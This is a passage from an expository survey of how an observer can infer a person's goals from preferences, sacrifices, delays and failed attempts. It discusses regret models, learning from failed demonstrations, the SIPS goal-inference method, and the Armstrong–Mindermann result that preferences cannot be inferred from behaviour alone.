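$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1} r(s_t, a_t) + V(s_T)$$

V stands for what the person believes will follow, even if they are wrong. For example, someone may prefer a clip in which a robot walks to the left edge of a grid, away from a treasure, because they wrongly believe the robot will reappear on the right. A learner that estimates r and V separately can attribute this choice to the false belief and still infer that the person wants the treasure.

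Marklund and Van Roy tested this with two simulated people who had the same goal but different beliefs about the edges of a 5 × 5 grid. The learner recovered the shared reward from either person's choices, but it needed about 15,000 comparisons to reduce the typical error to 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1. That is a lot for 25 cells, especially since the simulated people's choices matched the model's assumptions exactly.

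Learning was faster when both clips ended in the same state, because the value of that state cancels out, as in the short-cut test. If A and B both ended in the state worth 10, people would choose B 98% of the time, and even a learner that fits summed rewards would correctly infer that the week of study has negative reward.

### Judging the decision

*Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2022) compares two clips of a fast car. In one, the car is about to hit a brick wall, but the clip ends before impact, so its total reward is 0. In the other, the car avoids a crash but gets scraped, which carries a small penalty. The summed-reward model ranks the first clip higher, even though that car is about to crash.

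They propose that people prefer the clip with less regret. Here regret means how far a clip falls short of the best that was possible from its first state. If nothing is random, it is

$$\text{regret} = V^*(s_0) - \Big(\sum_t r_t + V^*(s_T)\Big)$$

where V\* is the best achievable value. The probability of preferring a clip comes from the usual formula, with the difference in regret in place of the difference in summed reward. If clips A and B both start in a state worth 7, A has a regret of 0 and B a regret of 6, so the prediction is again 0.998. But if B starts in a state where 1 is the best anyone could get, its regret is also 0, and the model predicts an even split. It gives credit for good decisions, not for good starting positions. In tasks with chance, Knox and colleagues average over luck, so buying a lottery ticket is still a bad decision when the ticket wins.

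The regret model can also distinguish a cost from a pleasure in cases where summed rewards may not. Suppose every step has a reward of −1 until the person reaches a goal. If the reward were +1 instead, the totals of all clips of the same length would rise by the same amount, so the predicted preferences would not change. The best behaviour would reverse, however, because someone who enjoys every step should never finish. A learner that fits summed rewards to clips of equal length therefore can't tell the two cases apart. Knox and colleagues prove that a learner with unlimited preferences based on regret can always identify a reward with the right optimal behaviour.

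An experiment with participants recruited online tested which model describes people better. Participants learned a delivery game in which a van pays 1 or 2 dollars for most steps, earns 50 for reaching its destination and loses 50 for hitting a sheep. Excluding those who misunderstood the game left 1,812 preferences from 50 people. The average cross-entropy loss was 0.69 for guessing, 0.62 for summed reward and 0.57 for regret, which means the typical probability given to people's actual choices was 50%, 54% and 57%. Regret does better than summed reward, but neither model predicts individual choices well.

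More direct evidence that people look beyond the clip comes from pairs with the same difference in summed reward, where participants still tended to prefer the clip in which the van's prospects improved more. With small sets of preferences, the regret model also led to near-optimal driving more often than the summed-reward model did, while with large sets both succeeded. Knox and colleagues collected a second batch of comparisons solely to improve the summed-reward model's results, and without that batch the model did worse than driving at random.

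The regret model assumes that people recognise good decisions. Marklund and Van Roy show how this assumption fails for the person with the false belief about the grid. A learner that knows the real grid and assumes the person does too infers a large reward at the left edge. Summed reward also remains attractive because it is simpler to use and a lot of research builds on it, as *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025) notes.

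### When the learner uses the wrong model

Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward*, asked what happens if people choose by regret but the learner fits summed rewards. It then learns advantages, like the 0 for going round the rug and the −3.1 for crossing it. For someone with an exam to pass, a day of study scores 0 and a day off scores less than 0, so the learned values don't include the burden of studying.

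Treating advantages as rewards is harmless if the advantages are exact. The best action in every state has a reward of 0 and all the others have negative rewards, so an agent maximises its total by always taking the best action. Exact advantages are the true reward with potential-based shaping, using V\* as the potential. But they are specific to the original environment. If a shortcut to the exam result appears, a day of study still scores 0, and the agent has no reason to look for anything better.

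Learned advantages are never exact, and preferences between clips of equal length cannot determine what constant is added to every step. If the constant is too high, an agent can loop forever to collect reward, and if it is too low, the agent ends the task as soon as it can. Knox and colleagues ran 1,080 tests on small grids, comparing an agent that treated the learned numbers as rewards with one that simply took the highest-scoring action. The two agents' results differed in 75 tests. In 73 of these, the total reward of the best loop and whether the right behaviour was to finish correctly predicted which agent did better. Adding steps with a reward of 0 after the end of the task reduced the problem but did not remove it.

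They apply the same reasoning to chatbots. Developers had trained chatbots on people's preferences between replies, as if each reply had no effect on the rest of the conversation. If those preferences reflect regret, the learned score is the reply's advantage, and choosing the highest-scoring reply makes sense even in a long conversation.

Mistaking value for reward is much worse. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy use an example with three states. The agent starts in a waiting state, which it can leave only with a small probability at each step. It then reaches a costly step, where it can either stay or go on to a prize, after which it returns to waiting. With a prize of 20 and a 1 in 15 chance of leaving the waiting state, the numbers are:

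| State | True reward | Value, compared with waiting |
|---|---|---|
| Waiting | 0 | 0 |
| Costly step | −1 | 16.8 |
| Prize | 20 | 18.9 |

The best policy always moves on and earns about 1.1 per step on average. If the learner mistakes the values for rewards, moving on appears to earn 2.1 per step, while staying at the step with a true reward of −1 appears to earn 16.8. The agent therefore stays there forever, which is the worst possible result. A mix of 87% true reward and 13% value is enough to cause this.

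Marklund and colleagues prove that a learner makes this mistake if people compare single steps from the same state with the future in mind, and the learned reward depends only on the state reached. The damage is severe when the goal is hard to revisit and the sacrifice is easy to repeat. They cite a 2018 experiment in which an agent with a learned reward played Montezuma's Revenge, climbed a ladder on the way to a key, and stayed on the top rung. They also imagine an AI therapist for people who wash their hands compulsively. Human therapists ask a patient to resist for a minute, then for longer. A program that learned from the therapists' choices might repeat the one-minute exercise indefinitely, because a cured patient leaves and provides no further reward.

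### Costs as evidence of value

An observer who already knows that something is a cost can infer how much a person wants a goal from how much of that cost they accept to reach it. Even infants seem to make this inference, as Liu, Ullman and colleagues found in *Ten-month-old infants infer the value of goals from the costs of actions* (2017).

In their first experiment, infants watched an animated circle that could jump over a barrier to reach a square or a triangle. The circle jumped a low barrier for the square but refused a medium one. For the triangle, it jumped the medium barrier but refused a high one. If the circle acts whenever the reward R of reaching a shape exceeds the cost c of the jump, its choices imply

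$$c_{\text{low}} < R_{\text{square}} < c_{\text{medium}} < R_{\text{triangle}} < c_{\text{high}}$$

so the circle must value the triangle more. The refusal for the square is essential. The two jumps alone would show only that the square is worth more than a low barrier and the triangle more than a medium one, and the square could still be worth more than the triangle.

The refusals are also evidence that the circle doesn't simply enjoy jumping. If it did, it should not refuse a medium barrier for one shape and accept the same barrier for the other. The 99 boring days provide no such evidence, because the person never refused anything.

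The infants then saw the circle choose between the two shapes with no barrier. Infants tend to look longer at events they don't expect, and these infants looked for an average of 28.4 seconds when the circle chose the square and 21.8 seconds when it chose the triangle. Two further experiments replaced the barriers with ramps and then with gaps, to rule out explanations based on speed, distance or height. Across all 80 infants, the averages were 27.0 and 21.6 seconds. The circle approached each shape equally often, so the infants could not have relied on counting its choices. But looking times show only which shape the infants expected the circle to choose, not how much more they thought the circle valued it, and the experiments covered only physical effort.

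### Costs paid for someone else

Liu and colleagues point out that a person reaching for an apple may be hungry or may be getting it for someone else. This matters because all the calculations so far have assumed that the person who gives something up is the one who eventually benefits.

Suppose clip A shows someone giving up 3 to help a neighbour, and the 10 at the end belongs to the neighbour. An observer who counts only the helper's own future gains values the end state at 0, and the predicted preference for A falls back to 0.018. A longer record wouldn't change this, since the helper never gets the 3 back. A measure of progress based on the helper's own situation would show only a loss, even if every step brought them closer to what they wanted.

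The observer has to include the neighbour's situation in the state and give it a weight w in the helper's objective. If the helper gives up 3 so that the neighbour gains 10, then 10w > 3, so w is above 0.3. If the helper refuses to give up 3 when the neighbour would gain only 5, w is below 0.6. These bounds are valid if the helper expects nothing in return and doesn't enjoy the task itself. The observer can check this by looking for cases where the neighbour would never find out who helped, or would gain nothing. Someone who still helps when the neighbour gains nothing probably has another reason for doing it.

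### Waiting until the last day

People also put off sacrifices that they are willing to make. Steinhardt and Evans simulate an observer watching Alice, who has nine days to do a tedious task such as writing a paper. She loses 1 unit of reward by doing the work and gains R by finishing, minus a tiny penalty for delay. Alice relaxes for eight days and does the work on the ninth.

If Alice were fully rational, she would work on day 1 or never. After six days of waiting, a model that assumes optimal choice with random errors therefore assigns a very high probability to R being below 1, which would mean she doesn't care about the task. When she then does it, the estimate of R returns to roughly where it started, because the model now treats the whole sequence as very noisy behaviour. It infers almost nothing about R from the one day she accepted the cost.

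The second model allows for hyperbolic discounting, which in its usual form divides a reward or cost by 1 + kd, where d is the delay and k measures impatience. Suppose k = 1, R = 2.5, and the reward comes a day after the work. Working today is worth −1 + 2.5/2 = 0.25 to Alice. Working tomorrow is worth −1/2 + 2.5/3 = 0.33, and working the day after that is worth 0.29. She therefore plans to work tomorrow, but when tomorrow comes, the same calculation leads her to put it off again. On the last day she can't postpone the work, so she does it, because 0.25 is more than the 0 she would get from not working.

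This model never assigns a high probability to Alice not caring about the paper. It doesn't establish that she cares either, since waiting fits both a low R and a high k. Steinhardt and Evans made up Alice's behaviour, so the simulation shows what each model would infer but not how common such cases are. Offering Alice a binding appointment to work tomorrow would provide more evidence. With the numbers above, she would accept, whereas someone who didn't care about the paper would refuse.

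### How far ahead is the person looking?

Even with ordinary discounting, the inferred worth of a distant goal depends heavily on the discount factor. Suppose each of the 99 boring days has a reward of −1. Without discounting, starting makes sense if the goal is worth more than 99. With γ = 0.99 it has to be worth more than 170, and with γ = 0.9 more than about 340,000. An observer who wrongly assumes γ = 0.9 will find it much easier to believe that the person enjoys the work.

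It is therefore surprising that a horizon shorter than the true one often gives better results, as Xu, Doshi-Velez and Hsu (2023) found in *On the Effective Horizon of Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. Their explanation is overfitting. With a longer horizon, more policies are optimal under some reward, so a learner with few demonstrations has more ways to fit them by accident. They prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the loss from using the learned reward is at most

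$$\frac{2R_{\max}}{(1-\hat\gamma)^2}\sqrt{\frac{1}{2N}\ln\frac{|S|\,|\Pi|}{\delta}} \;+\; \frac{(\gamma-\hat\gamma)\,R_{\max}}{(1-\gamma)(1-\hat\gamma)}$$

Here γ is the true discount factor, γ̂ the one the learner uses, N the number of recorded actions, |S| the number of states, |Π| the number of policies that can be optimal under γ̂, and R_max the largest possible reward. The first term grows with γ̂ and the second shrinks, so an intermediate γ̂ may be best, but the bound is too loose to locate it. With γ = 0.99 and γ̂ = 0.9, the second term alone is 90% of the largest possible loss.

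Xu and colleagues also tested a practical method on four kinds of grid world with a true γ of 0.99. They fitted a reward to 80% of the demonstrations for each of 20 discount factors, and kept the factor that best predicted the other 20%. The best factor was below 0.99 for every amount of data. As the data increased, it fell sharply and then gradually rose, but the bound explains only the rise.

They measured success by how often the learned policy chose the expert's action in the same grid world. This is a sensible test of copying an expert but a weak test of recognising a sacrifice, because a learner with a short horizon can copy someone who plans far ahead by attaching rewards to the steps along the way. It then treats the boring work as rewarding in itself.

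If the observer already knows what someone wants, they can infer the person's discounting instead. *Reinforcement Learning with Non-Exponential Discounting* (2022) does this using the moments when a person switches from one action to another. The two actions should be about equally attractive at those moments, so the method looks for the discount function that brings their values closest together.

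When a person's goal and patience are both unknown, comparing people who share a goal but differ in patience helps. An impatient person will still do work that looks boring if they enjoy it, but not if its only benefit comes in the distant future. In *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Multiple Planning Horizons*, Yao, Pan and colleagues (2024) infer one shared reward and a separate discount factor for each expert, since a wrong discount factor can rule out the true reward. In one test, the experts choose between a small reward nearby and a large one far away.

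Yao and colleagues searched for discount factors in steps of 0.01, using experts whose policies they knew exactly. With three experts, only the true discount factors were consistent with any reward in all three test problems. With two experts in the simplest problem, every pair of discount factors they tried was consistent with some reward, and about 40% of those rewards did poorly on new tasks. When they used their own algorithms to learn the discount factors, they could tell which expert was more patient, but not always by how much.

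## What does a failed attempt reveal about the goal?

A long enough record of a sacrifice usually includes the result the person wanted, but a record of a failed attempt doesn't. If a golfer putts and the ball stops a foot short of the hole, the observer last sees the ball on the grass. A method that treats the final state as the goal infers that the golfer wanted the ball there. Elapsed-time labels lead to the same conclusion, as they did for the trip to the closed café.

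Very young children seem to avoid mistaking the outcome of a failed attempt for its goal. *Online Bayesian Goal Inference for Boundedly-Rational Planning Agents* cites work by Warneken and Tomasello in which 18-month-old infants offered to help adults after watching their plans fail, which the infants could hardly have done if they had thought the adults intended the outcome. Inferring the goal is easier for a machine if someone tells it which attempts failed.

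### Searching around the failures

Robotics researchers have often discarded failed demonstrations. In *Donut as I do*, Grollman and Billard (2011) treated them as examples of what not to do. A failure also gives some information about what to do, because the person was trying to succeed and may have come close. According to Brown and colleagues, Grollman and Billard's method needs a person to label the failures and sort them into overshoots and undershoots. For a putt, this would place the right speed between that of the fastest ball that stopped short and that of the slowest one that ran past.

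Grollman and Billard (2012), in *Robot Learning from Failed Demonstrations*, describe a version that needs no sorting. The program fits bell curves to the velocities that the person used in each situation. If the demonstrations had succeeded, the robot would use the average velocity. Because they failed, the program replaces each bell curve with a "donut", which at its most exploratory is

$$D(v) = 2\,N(v \mid \mu,\, s^2) - N(v \mid \mu,\, s^2/4)$$

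Here v is the velocity, μ is the person's average, and N is a bell curve with the given mean and variance. Subtracting the narrower curve leaves a probability of zero at μ and a peak on either side, about one s away. The robot uses nearly the full donut where the person's attempts varied a lot, but where they hardly varied, the curve stays close to an ordinary bell and the robot copies the average.

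This is risky when the failures lie on both sides of success. If one putt was too soft and another too hard, the right speed is near their average, but a single donut-shaped distribution fitted to both has its hole there, so it gives the right speed a low probability. Sorting the failures before fitting avoids this problem.

Grollman and Billard tested the method on two robot tasks, flipping a foam block onto its end and launching a ball into a basket. Starting from two failed human demonstrations, the robot needed an average of 4.2 attempts for the block and 6.7 for the basket, although nobody scored its attempts along the way. It was no faster when cameras scored them (4.3 and 7.7 attempts). PoWER, an established method that relies on scores, needed 4.6 and 11.0. The experiments were small, with ten sets of demonstrations for the block and three for the basket. The robot never infers a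 goal. It varies its movements until an attempt works, so someone or something still has to recognise success.

The method did worse when the robot had more quantities to vary. Grollman and Billard asked six people to try settings for simulated golf shots and an abstract search task until they succeeded. They then gave a program only the failed attempts. The table shows the average number of tries the program needed on one of the harder tasks, which had only one correct answer.

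| Person | Search around all failures | Same, avoiding each failure | Same, with avoidance weighted by recency | Search around the last failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| S | 3,356 | 6,547 | 4,331 | 335 |
| G | 13,000 | 274,418 | 176,828 | 64,756 |
| M | 1,061 | 759 | 597 | 420 |
| K | 446 | 135 | 187 | 51 |
| J | 60 | 59 | 56 | 198 |
| D | 147 | 80 | 83 | 45 |

Searching around the last failure worked best for four of the six people, beating a more elaborate use of the same data, though for J the last failure was the worst place to search. Grollman and Billard conclude that it is valid to assume that people improve over time. But the participants continued until they succeeded, so the last failure often came right before a success. Someone who gives up may well end on a worse attempt.

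Grollman and Billard also explain why the positions of failures can be hard to interpret. A cluster of attempts in one place may mean that the person thought success was near, or that they had tried everything there and the robot should look elsewhere.

Rai, de Chambrier and Billard, in *Learning from Failed Demonstrations in Unreliable Systems*, later had more success with a robot that learned ping pong from failed demonstrations. The robot ended up more reliable than any individual demonstrator. It also learned faster from the failed demonstrations than from a random strategy, especially when it had many quantities to vary, which supports the basic idea better than the golf results do.

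### Matching successes and avoiding failures

A robot can learn to avoid a failed movement without learning what was wrong with it. In *Inverse reinforcement learning from failure*, Shiarlis, Messias and Whiteson (2016) infer a reward function from both successes and failures. They describe each attempt by its features, such as how long the robot moved slowly and whether the bowl ended up on the stack. Brown and colleagues note that the method needs a label for every attempt and assumes that the reward is a weighted sum of known features.

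Let f^D be the average feature counts of the successes, f^F those of the failures, and f^π those of the robot's policy π. Pan, Ohn-Bar and colleagues (2018), in *Human-Interactive Subgoal Supervision for Efficient Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, restate the objective in full. Solving for one auxiliary variable reduces it to

$$\max_\pi \; H(\pi) + \frac{1}{2\lambda}\,\lVert f^\pi - f^F \rVert^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad f^\pi = f^D$$

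The term H measures the randomness of the policy, as in maximum-entropy IRL. The second term rewards distance from the failures, and the constraint requires the policy to match the successes. The reward weights have two corresponding parts, θ_d for the successes and θ_f for the failures:

$$\theta_d \leftarrow \theta_d - \alpha\,(f^\pi - f^D), \qquad \theta_f = \frac{f^\pi - f^F}{\lambda}$$

The first update, with step size α, raises the weight of any feature the policy produces less often than the successes do. The second part gives positive weight to features the policy produces more often than the failures do, and negative weight to features it produces less often. The program lowers λ during training, so the failures gain influence as the policy improves.

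Shiarlis and colleagues report that on simulated and real-robot data, their method converged faster and generalised better than the same kind of IRL trained only on successes, especially when there were few successes. The method's objective may explain these gains. If successes and failures start from the same states, a policy that matches the successes exactly is at a fixed distance from the failures, so the failures can't change which policy is best, although they may help the program find it sooner. Failures can change the result when they start in states that no success covers.

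Other methods also use failures to fill gaps in the data. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Leveraged Gaussian Processes* (Lee, Choi and Oh) uses them to learn about regions with low reward, which good demonstrators avoid. *Learning Virtual Grasp with Failed Demonstrations via Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Xie, Li and Zhang) uses each failure as a constraint that rules out the rewards on one side of a boundary. In the kitchen, for example, labelling the trip across the rug a failure would rule out every rug penalty below 0.9.

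### When the failure was nearly a success

A label for a whole attempt condemns the good parts along with the bad. Suppose successful operators move slowly for 5 seconds on average and put the bowl on the stack. Another operator moves slowly for 12 seconds, does everything right, and drops the bowl at the last moment. If the policy currently matches the successes and λ is 1, the failure contributes these weights:

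| Feature | Successes | Failure | Weight from the failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seconds of slow movement | 5 | 12 | −7 |
| Bowl on the stack | 1 | 0 | +1 |
| Bowl on the floor | 0 | 1 | −1 |

The failure counts most heavily against moving slowly, which probably had nothing to do with the drop. Measuring slow movement in minutes would shrink that weight but not change its sign. The matching requirement counteracts the error in situations that the successes cover, but the robot may learn to hurry in new ones.

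Anything that successful and failed attempts have in common cancels out, so only incidental differences between them can mislead the inference. With hundreds of failures, most of these differences would average out, but with one or two they can't. Reward models trained on failed robot runs have a similar problem if their labels compare only whole runs. In 2018, the survey *An Algorithmic Perspective on Imitation Learning* still listed detecting and removing unnecessary motion in demonstrations as an open problem.

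Dividing the task into parts helps. In the system Pan and colleagues propose, a person first demonstrates the whole task and marks the subgoals, such as the position from which a car can turn into a parking space. The learner attempts each part, and the person gives further demonstrations only for the parts it fails. The reward calculation also uses the learner's failures, which can count against one part of the route instead of all of it. On several path-planning tasks, this system needed only a fraction of the demonstrations required by ordinary IRL.

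The limits that Kim and colleagues use instead of rankings could also distinguish an operator who dropped the bowl at the last moment from one who never picked it up. But setting such a limit requires knowing what the operator was trying to do.

### A person who plans only so far

Often nobody has labelled the attempt as a failure, and the observer is still trying to work out the goal. Brown and colleagues mention methods that tolerate a few unlabelled bad demonstrations, but these methods need most of the demonstrations to come from experts in order to identify the bad ones, so they don't help with a single attempt.

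*Online Bayesian Goal Inference for Boundedly-Rational Planning Agents* introduced Sequential Inverse Plan Search (SIPS) in 2020 to infer goals from failed attempts. SIPS assumes that people plan a few steps ahead, act, and then plan again, so their first few steps sometimes turn out to be a mistake.

In the SIPS model, a person with a goal first draws a random search budget, which is the number of states they will consider before acting. The average in the main experiments was 38. The person then searches mentally from where they are. Each state s gets a total f(s), the steps needed to get there plus a rough estimate of the steps from there to the goal, and the person considers it next with probability

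$$P(s) \propto \exp\big(-f(s)/\tau\big)$$

When the budget runs out, they head for the last state they considered. When they get there, or if something unexpected happens on the way, they draw a new budget and plan again.

The parameter τ controls how random the search is. The experiments mostly used 0.1, which makes a state that looks one step worse about 22,000 times less likely to come next. The search is therefore rarely random except when it chooses between equally promising states. Most of the person's mistakes come from stopping too soon and from rough estimates that ignore obstacles such as locked doors.

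This produces backtracking in the corridor, where the key is at −3 and the locked door is just before the goal at +3. Suppose the person starts at cell 0 with a budget of three states, and the rough estimate is the distance to +3. The search covers cells 0, +1 and +2, because each looks like part of a three-step route, so the person walks to the door without thinking about how to open it. If the next budget is a dozen states, the search finds the route back to the key and then to the goal, and the person turns round.

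Suppose an observer considers two possible goals, the cell behind the door and a mug next to the key. If the observer models the person as Boltzmann-rational, with a cost of 1 per step, the two goals remain equally likely all the way to −3, because for both goals the best move is always left and each step right adds two steps to the trip. If the observer models the person as a limited planner, the first two steps make it nearly certain that the goal is the cell behind the door, because someone who wanted the mug would almost never have considered going right.

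### Tracking goals and plans together

The observer can't see the person's plans, so SIPS keeps many hypotheses, each with a goal and a partial plan. In the illustrated examples, it starts with 30 for each goal. After each observed step, it raises the weight of hypotheses that predicted the step and lowers the weight of the others. When a hypothetical plan runs out, SIPS simulates another short search to extend it. This saves a lot of computation because the observer never has to solve the whole problem for every goal.

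From time to time, SIPS drops hypotheses that have lost nearly all their weight and puts copies of the better ones in their place. It can also bring back a dropped goal if the person is now close to it, or revise a hypothetical plan from the point where it stopped matching the person's actions. These revisions matter most for failures, because often few of the original hypotheses included the failed plan.

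### Two walks through a maze

The researchers illustrated the method with mazes that contain a red, a yellow and a blue gem. Some gems are behind locked doors, and each key opens only one door.

In the first maze, the agent's goal is the blue gem, which requires two keys. It picks up one key, walks past the second and unlocks a door. At this point SIPS assigns the highest probability to the yellow gem, and people who watched the same moves also thought it most likely. Then the agent turns back towards the second key. That would be pointless if its goal were the yellow gem, and the blue gem becomes the most probable goal under SIPS.

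In the second maze, the agent also wants the blue gem, but its mistake can't be undone. After the agent picks up a key, SIPS's estimate is still split among all three gems. The agent then walks past the door to the red gem, which rules out red. It ignores two keys it would need to reach the blue gem and heads for the first door on the way there. SIPS infers that the blue gem is the goal, and this inference doesn't change after the agent uses up its only key and can no longer reach the gem. A planner that stops planning early might well make this mistake, because opening the door brings the agent closer to the blue gem.

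The researchers compared SIPS with a method adapted from Ramírez and Geffner's work on goal recognition. That method assumes that the agent can still reach its goal, and it lowers a goal's probability for every step the agent takes beyond the shortest route to it. In the second maze, once the key was gone, it gave all three gems equal probability, including the red one, which it had already ruled out. In another maze, it inferred after the failure that the agent had wanted the yellow gem, the only one still within reach. This repeats the golf-ball error of treating what is still possible after a failure as what the agent wanted.

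### One bad plan or many bad steps

Bayesian IRL that assumes a Boltzmann-rational agent made a different mistake in the first maze. It still gave the yellow gem a high probability after the agent turned back, because random errors make undoing a step fairly likely under any goal.

The illustrated mazes use β = 5 and a discount factor of 0.9. Suppose a gem worth 1 is ten steps away, and the agent can step either towards it or away from it. The step towards it has a value of 0.9⁹ ≈ 0.39. The step away adds two steps to the trip, so it has a value of 0.9¹¹ ≈ 0.31. The Boltzmann formula gives the step away a probability of 41%, so a few steps back are only weak evidence that the agent wants something else.

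Raising β would make each step stronger evidence, but it wouldn't solve the problem. If the agent takes five steps towards the yellow gem and five steps back, the Boltzmann model counts five errors for either goal, the steps out if the agent wanted the blue gem and the steps back if it wanted the yellow one. The observer therefore returns to roughly even odds only when the agent has retraced the whole detour. In the SIPS model, a single short search can explain all five steps out, so the evidence shifts as soon as the agent turns round.

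The discounting in this baseline caused a further error. Near goals have higher values than distant ones, so the difference in value between good and bad steps is larger, and the formula gives good steps a higher probability. An early step that suited all three gems therefore counted in favour of the nearest one. In the second maze, this helped make red the most likely gem. Red stayed the most likely even after the agent had wasted its key, because no gem was then within reach, so every action had the same value and the probabilities stopped changing.

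### How strong is the evidence?

To compare SIPS with human judgement, the researchers showed people ten trajectories, six of which were clearly inefficient or failed. At regular intervals, the participants rated how likely each gem was to be the goal. Their average ratings correlated at 0.89 with SIPS and 0.51 with Bayesian IRL. This was a pilot study, with eight participants according to the main text and five according to the supplement. The correlations measure agreement with people, who can also misjudge the goal, as they did early in the first maze.

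A larger test measured accuracy. The table shows the results three quarters of the way through trajectories in the gem mazes, along with the average computing time.

| Method | True gem ranked first | Average probability of the true gem | Seconds per step |
|---|---|---|---|
| SIPS | 74% | 0.61 | 0.86 |
| Bayesian IRL | 33% | 0.33 | 154 |
| Bayesian IRL, shown the trajectories in advance | 80% | 0.42 | 7.0 |

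The 33% is the accuracy of guessing among three gems. The mazes have around 100,000 states, and the program never finished computing how a Boltzmann-rational agent would behave in them. This result shows that the standard method is too slow here, not that its model of people is wrong. The version given the trajectories in advance could concentrate on the states that mattered, and it picked the right gem slightly more often than SIPS did, though with much less confidence.

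The method adapted from Ramírez and Geffner ranked the true gem first 83% of the time on the inefficient trajectories, compared with 70% for SIPS, but it took more than three times as long per step.

We can learn little about failures from these averages. Three of the four kinds of task were puzzles about taxis, lettered blocks and computer attacks, and the researchers note that most of the tasks didn't allow irreversible mistakes. They also ran the test without the step that revives dropped goals and revises plans, which they say is needed when plans fail. And they generated the inefficient trajectories with the same planning model that SIPS assumes.

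SIPS remained fairly accurate on trajectories that five people produced, at 79% in the gem mazes and 73% on the blocks. The supplement describes recording the actions once the person had reached the goal, so these data probably include few or no failures. The evidence that SIPS can recognise the goal of a failed plan therefore comes mainly from a handful of designed examples. They show convincingly how the model works, but they don't establish how often it would be right about people.

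SIPS's accuracy also depends on the rough estimate that guides the simulated search. When the researchers generated block-stacking behaviour with a much cruder estimate than the one SIPS assumed, accuracy fell to 43%. Most of the drop came from the behaviour being nearly random, since SIPS reached only 37% even when it used the same crude estimate.

### Goals that nobody listed

SIPS needs a list of possible goals, which had between 3 and 20 entries in these experiments. It also needs the rules of the environment, and the experiments included no chance events. If a golfer misses because of a gust of wind or a false belief about the slope, the miss needs a different explanation from one caused by not planning far enough ahead.

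In *Infinite Ends from Finite Samples*, Zhi-Xuan, Kang and colleagues (2024) removed the need for a short list of possible goals. They tested their program on a game in which someone stacks lettered blocks to spell a word and an observer guesses the word. The available blocks could spell between 145 and 807 English words. The program uses the letters already stacked to generate a few possible words, then checks whether someone trying to spell each one would have made the moves so far.

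If someone stacks I on N on K, the program may suggest "pink". If they then put T on top of P, "pink" becomes much less likely, because they would have to take the T off to use the P. A program that only completed words would keep suggesting "pink".

The newer model also combines noisy action with limited planning. The person chooses actions by a Boltzmann formula that uses costs estimated from a limited search instead of the true costs. An observer can then attribute a long detour to poor planning and a single odd step to noise.

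Zhi-Xuan and colleagues compared the program with 100 people, measuring the overlap between its guesses and theirs on a scale from 0 to 1. The program scored between 0.33 and 0.36, depending on how many new words it suggested at each step, and came closest to people when it suggested only two. Checking every possible word scored 0.31, and completing words without checking the moves scored 0.30 to 0.32. These differences are small, but the program was about as accurate as checking every word and used a fraction of the computation.

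Some games began with misleading moves that only prepared for later ones, like walking away from the door to fetch the key. The early moves in one game led both the program and the participants to keep "atom" and "custom" among their main guesses. An observer who considers only a few goals at a time can be slow to drop a wrong one.

None of these games tests the case of the wasted key, because a player can always lift a block off again. In one game, the player put M on F, and the program and the participants correctly took this as evidence against "make" and "fake", since the move made both words harder to spell. The same reasoning would count against the blue gem in the second maze, because using up the only key made the gem impossible to get. The observer has to judge whether the person gave up the goal knowingly or didn't foresee the consequence, and that depends on how far ahead the person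 was planning.

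## Can the observer learn how the demonstrator errs?

The observer who recognised the wasted key as a planning mistake already had a model of how people plan. Methods that allow for random errors, exploration or impatience also assume how people go wrong before inferring the goal. People go wrong in many ways at once, so it would be useful to learn their errors from the demonstrations along with the goal. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) proved in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* that an observer can't learn these errors from behaviour alone, however much of it they see.

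### One trip, three explanations

Armstrong and Mindermann describe a person by a reward function R and a planner p, which turns any reward function into a policy. The planner includes all the person's biases and mistakes. An observer who knows the policy π has to find an R and a p for which p(R) = π.

Suppose someone carries the dripping pan round the rug. At least three pairs explain this choice:

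| Planner | Return for going round | Return for crossing | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Takes the best option | 8.1 | 5 | round |
| Takes the worst option | −8.1 | −5 | round |
| Always goes round | 0 | 0 | round |

The first person minds a wet rug. The second would be better off crossing it but always does the opposite of what serves their goal. The third has no goal and goes round out of habit. A robot taking over the job should go round the rug for the first person and straight across it for the second. Either route is fine for the third.

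Watching the second person in other kitchens wouldn't help, because wherever the first planner picks the best option under R, the reversed planner picks the same option under −R. This ambiguity is worse than not knowing the size of the rug penalty, which an observer could narrow down by lengthening the route around the rug.

Armstrong and Mindermann prove more generally that for any policy and any reward function, some planner maps the reward function to the policy. The proof takes one line, because a planner can ignore the reward function and always return that policy. They also use an earlier result about corrupted rewards to show that, whatever a helper does, the person might have a reward function under which the helper's regret is at least half the worst possible.

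### Why the simplest explanation doesn't win

The explanation that a person always does the opposite of what they want seems contrived, so it is natural to prefer simpler ones. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that outputs the planner and the reward.

Applying the planner to the reward produces the policy, so no pair that explains the behaviour can be much shorter than a program for the policy itself. But some useless pairs are barely longer. One is the habit planner with a reward of zero. Another combines a planner that takes the highest immediate reward with a reward of 1 for whatever the person does. This second pair treats every mistake as intended, which implies that the golfer whose ball stopped a foot short wanted it to stop there.

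The pair we would call correct is probably longer, because it has to specify the size of every bias. For example, one experiment found that the last digits of people's social security numbers influenced how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. Armstrong and Mindermann add that judgements of what is irrational vary between cultures and even within one person, so the correct pair contains information that isn't in the behaviour. They argue for this but state it as a conjecture.

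The reversed-person problem doesn't depend on that conjecture. Reversing both the planner and the reward adds only a few characters of code, so a goal and its opposite are always about equally simple. Penalising slow programs doesn't help either, because the habit planner runs as fast as the policy.

### Assumptions from outside the behaviour

People judge each other's goals all the time and often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share what they call normative assumptions, which are beliefs about which goals are likely and what counts as roughly sensible behaviour. Observers can't learn these assumptions from behaviour alone.

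Monotonic progress is one such assumption, which helps explain its appeal. If the person's situation improves at every step under R, it gets worse at every step under −R, so an observer who assumes progress can reject the reversed explanation. But that observer also misreads anyone whose situation really gets worse for a while.

Information about how a person reaches decisions could also help. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine Alice playing poker against Bob. She has a very strong hand that only one unlikely pair of cards can beat, but Bob is playing very confidently. Alice stays in. She may want the money and trust the odds, or she may want to flatter Bob by losing and take his confidence as a sign that he has the winning cards. Her move fits both goals, even though they are opposites.

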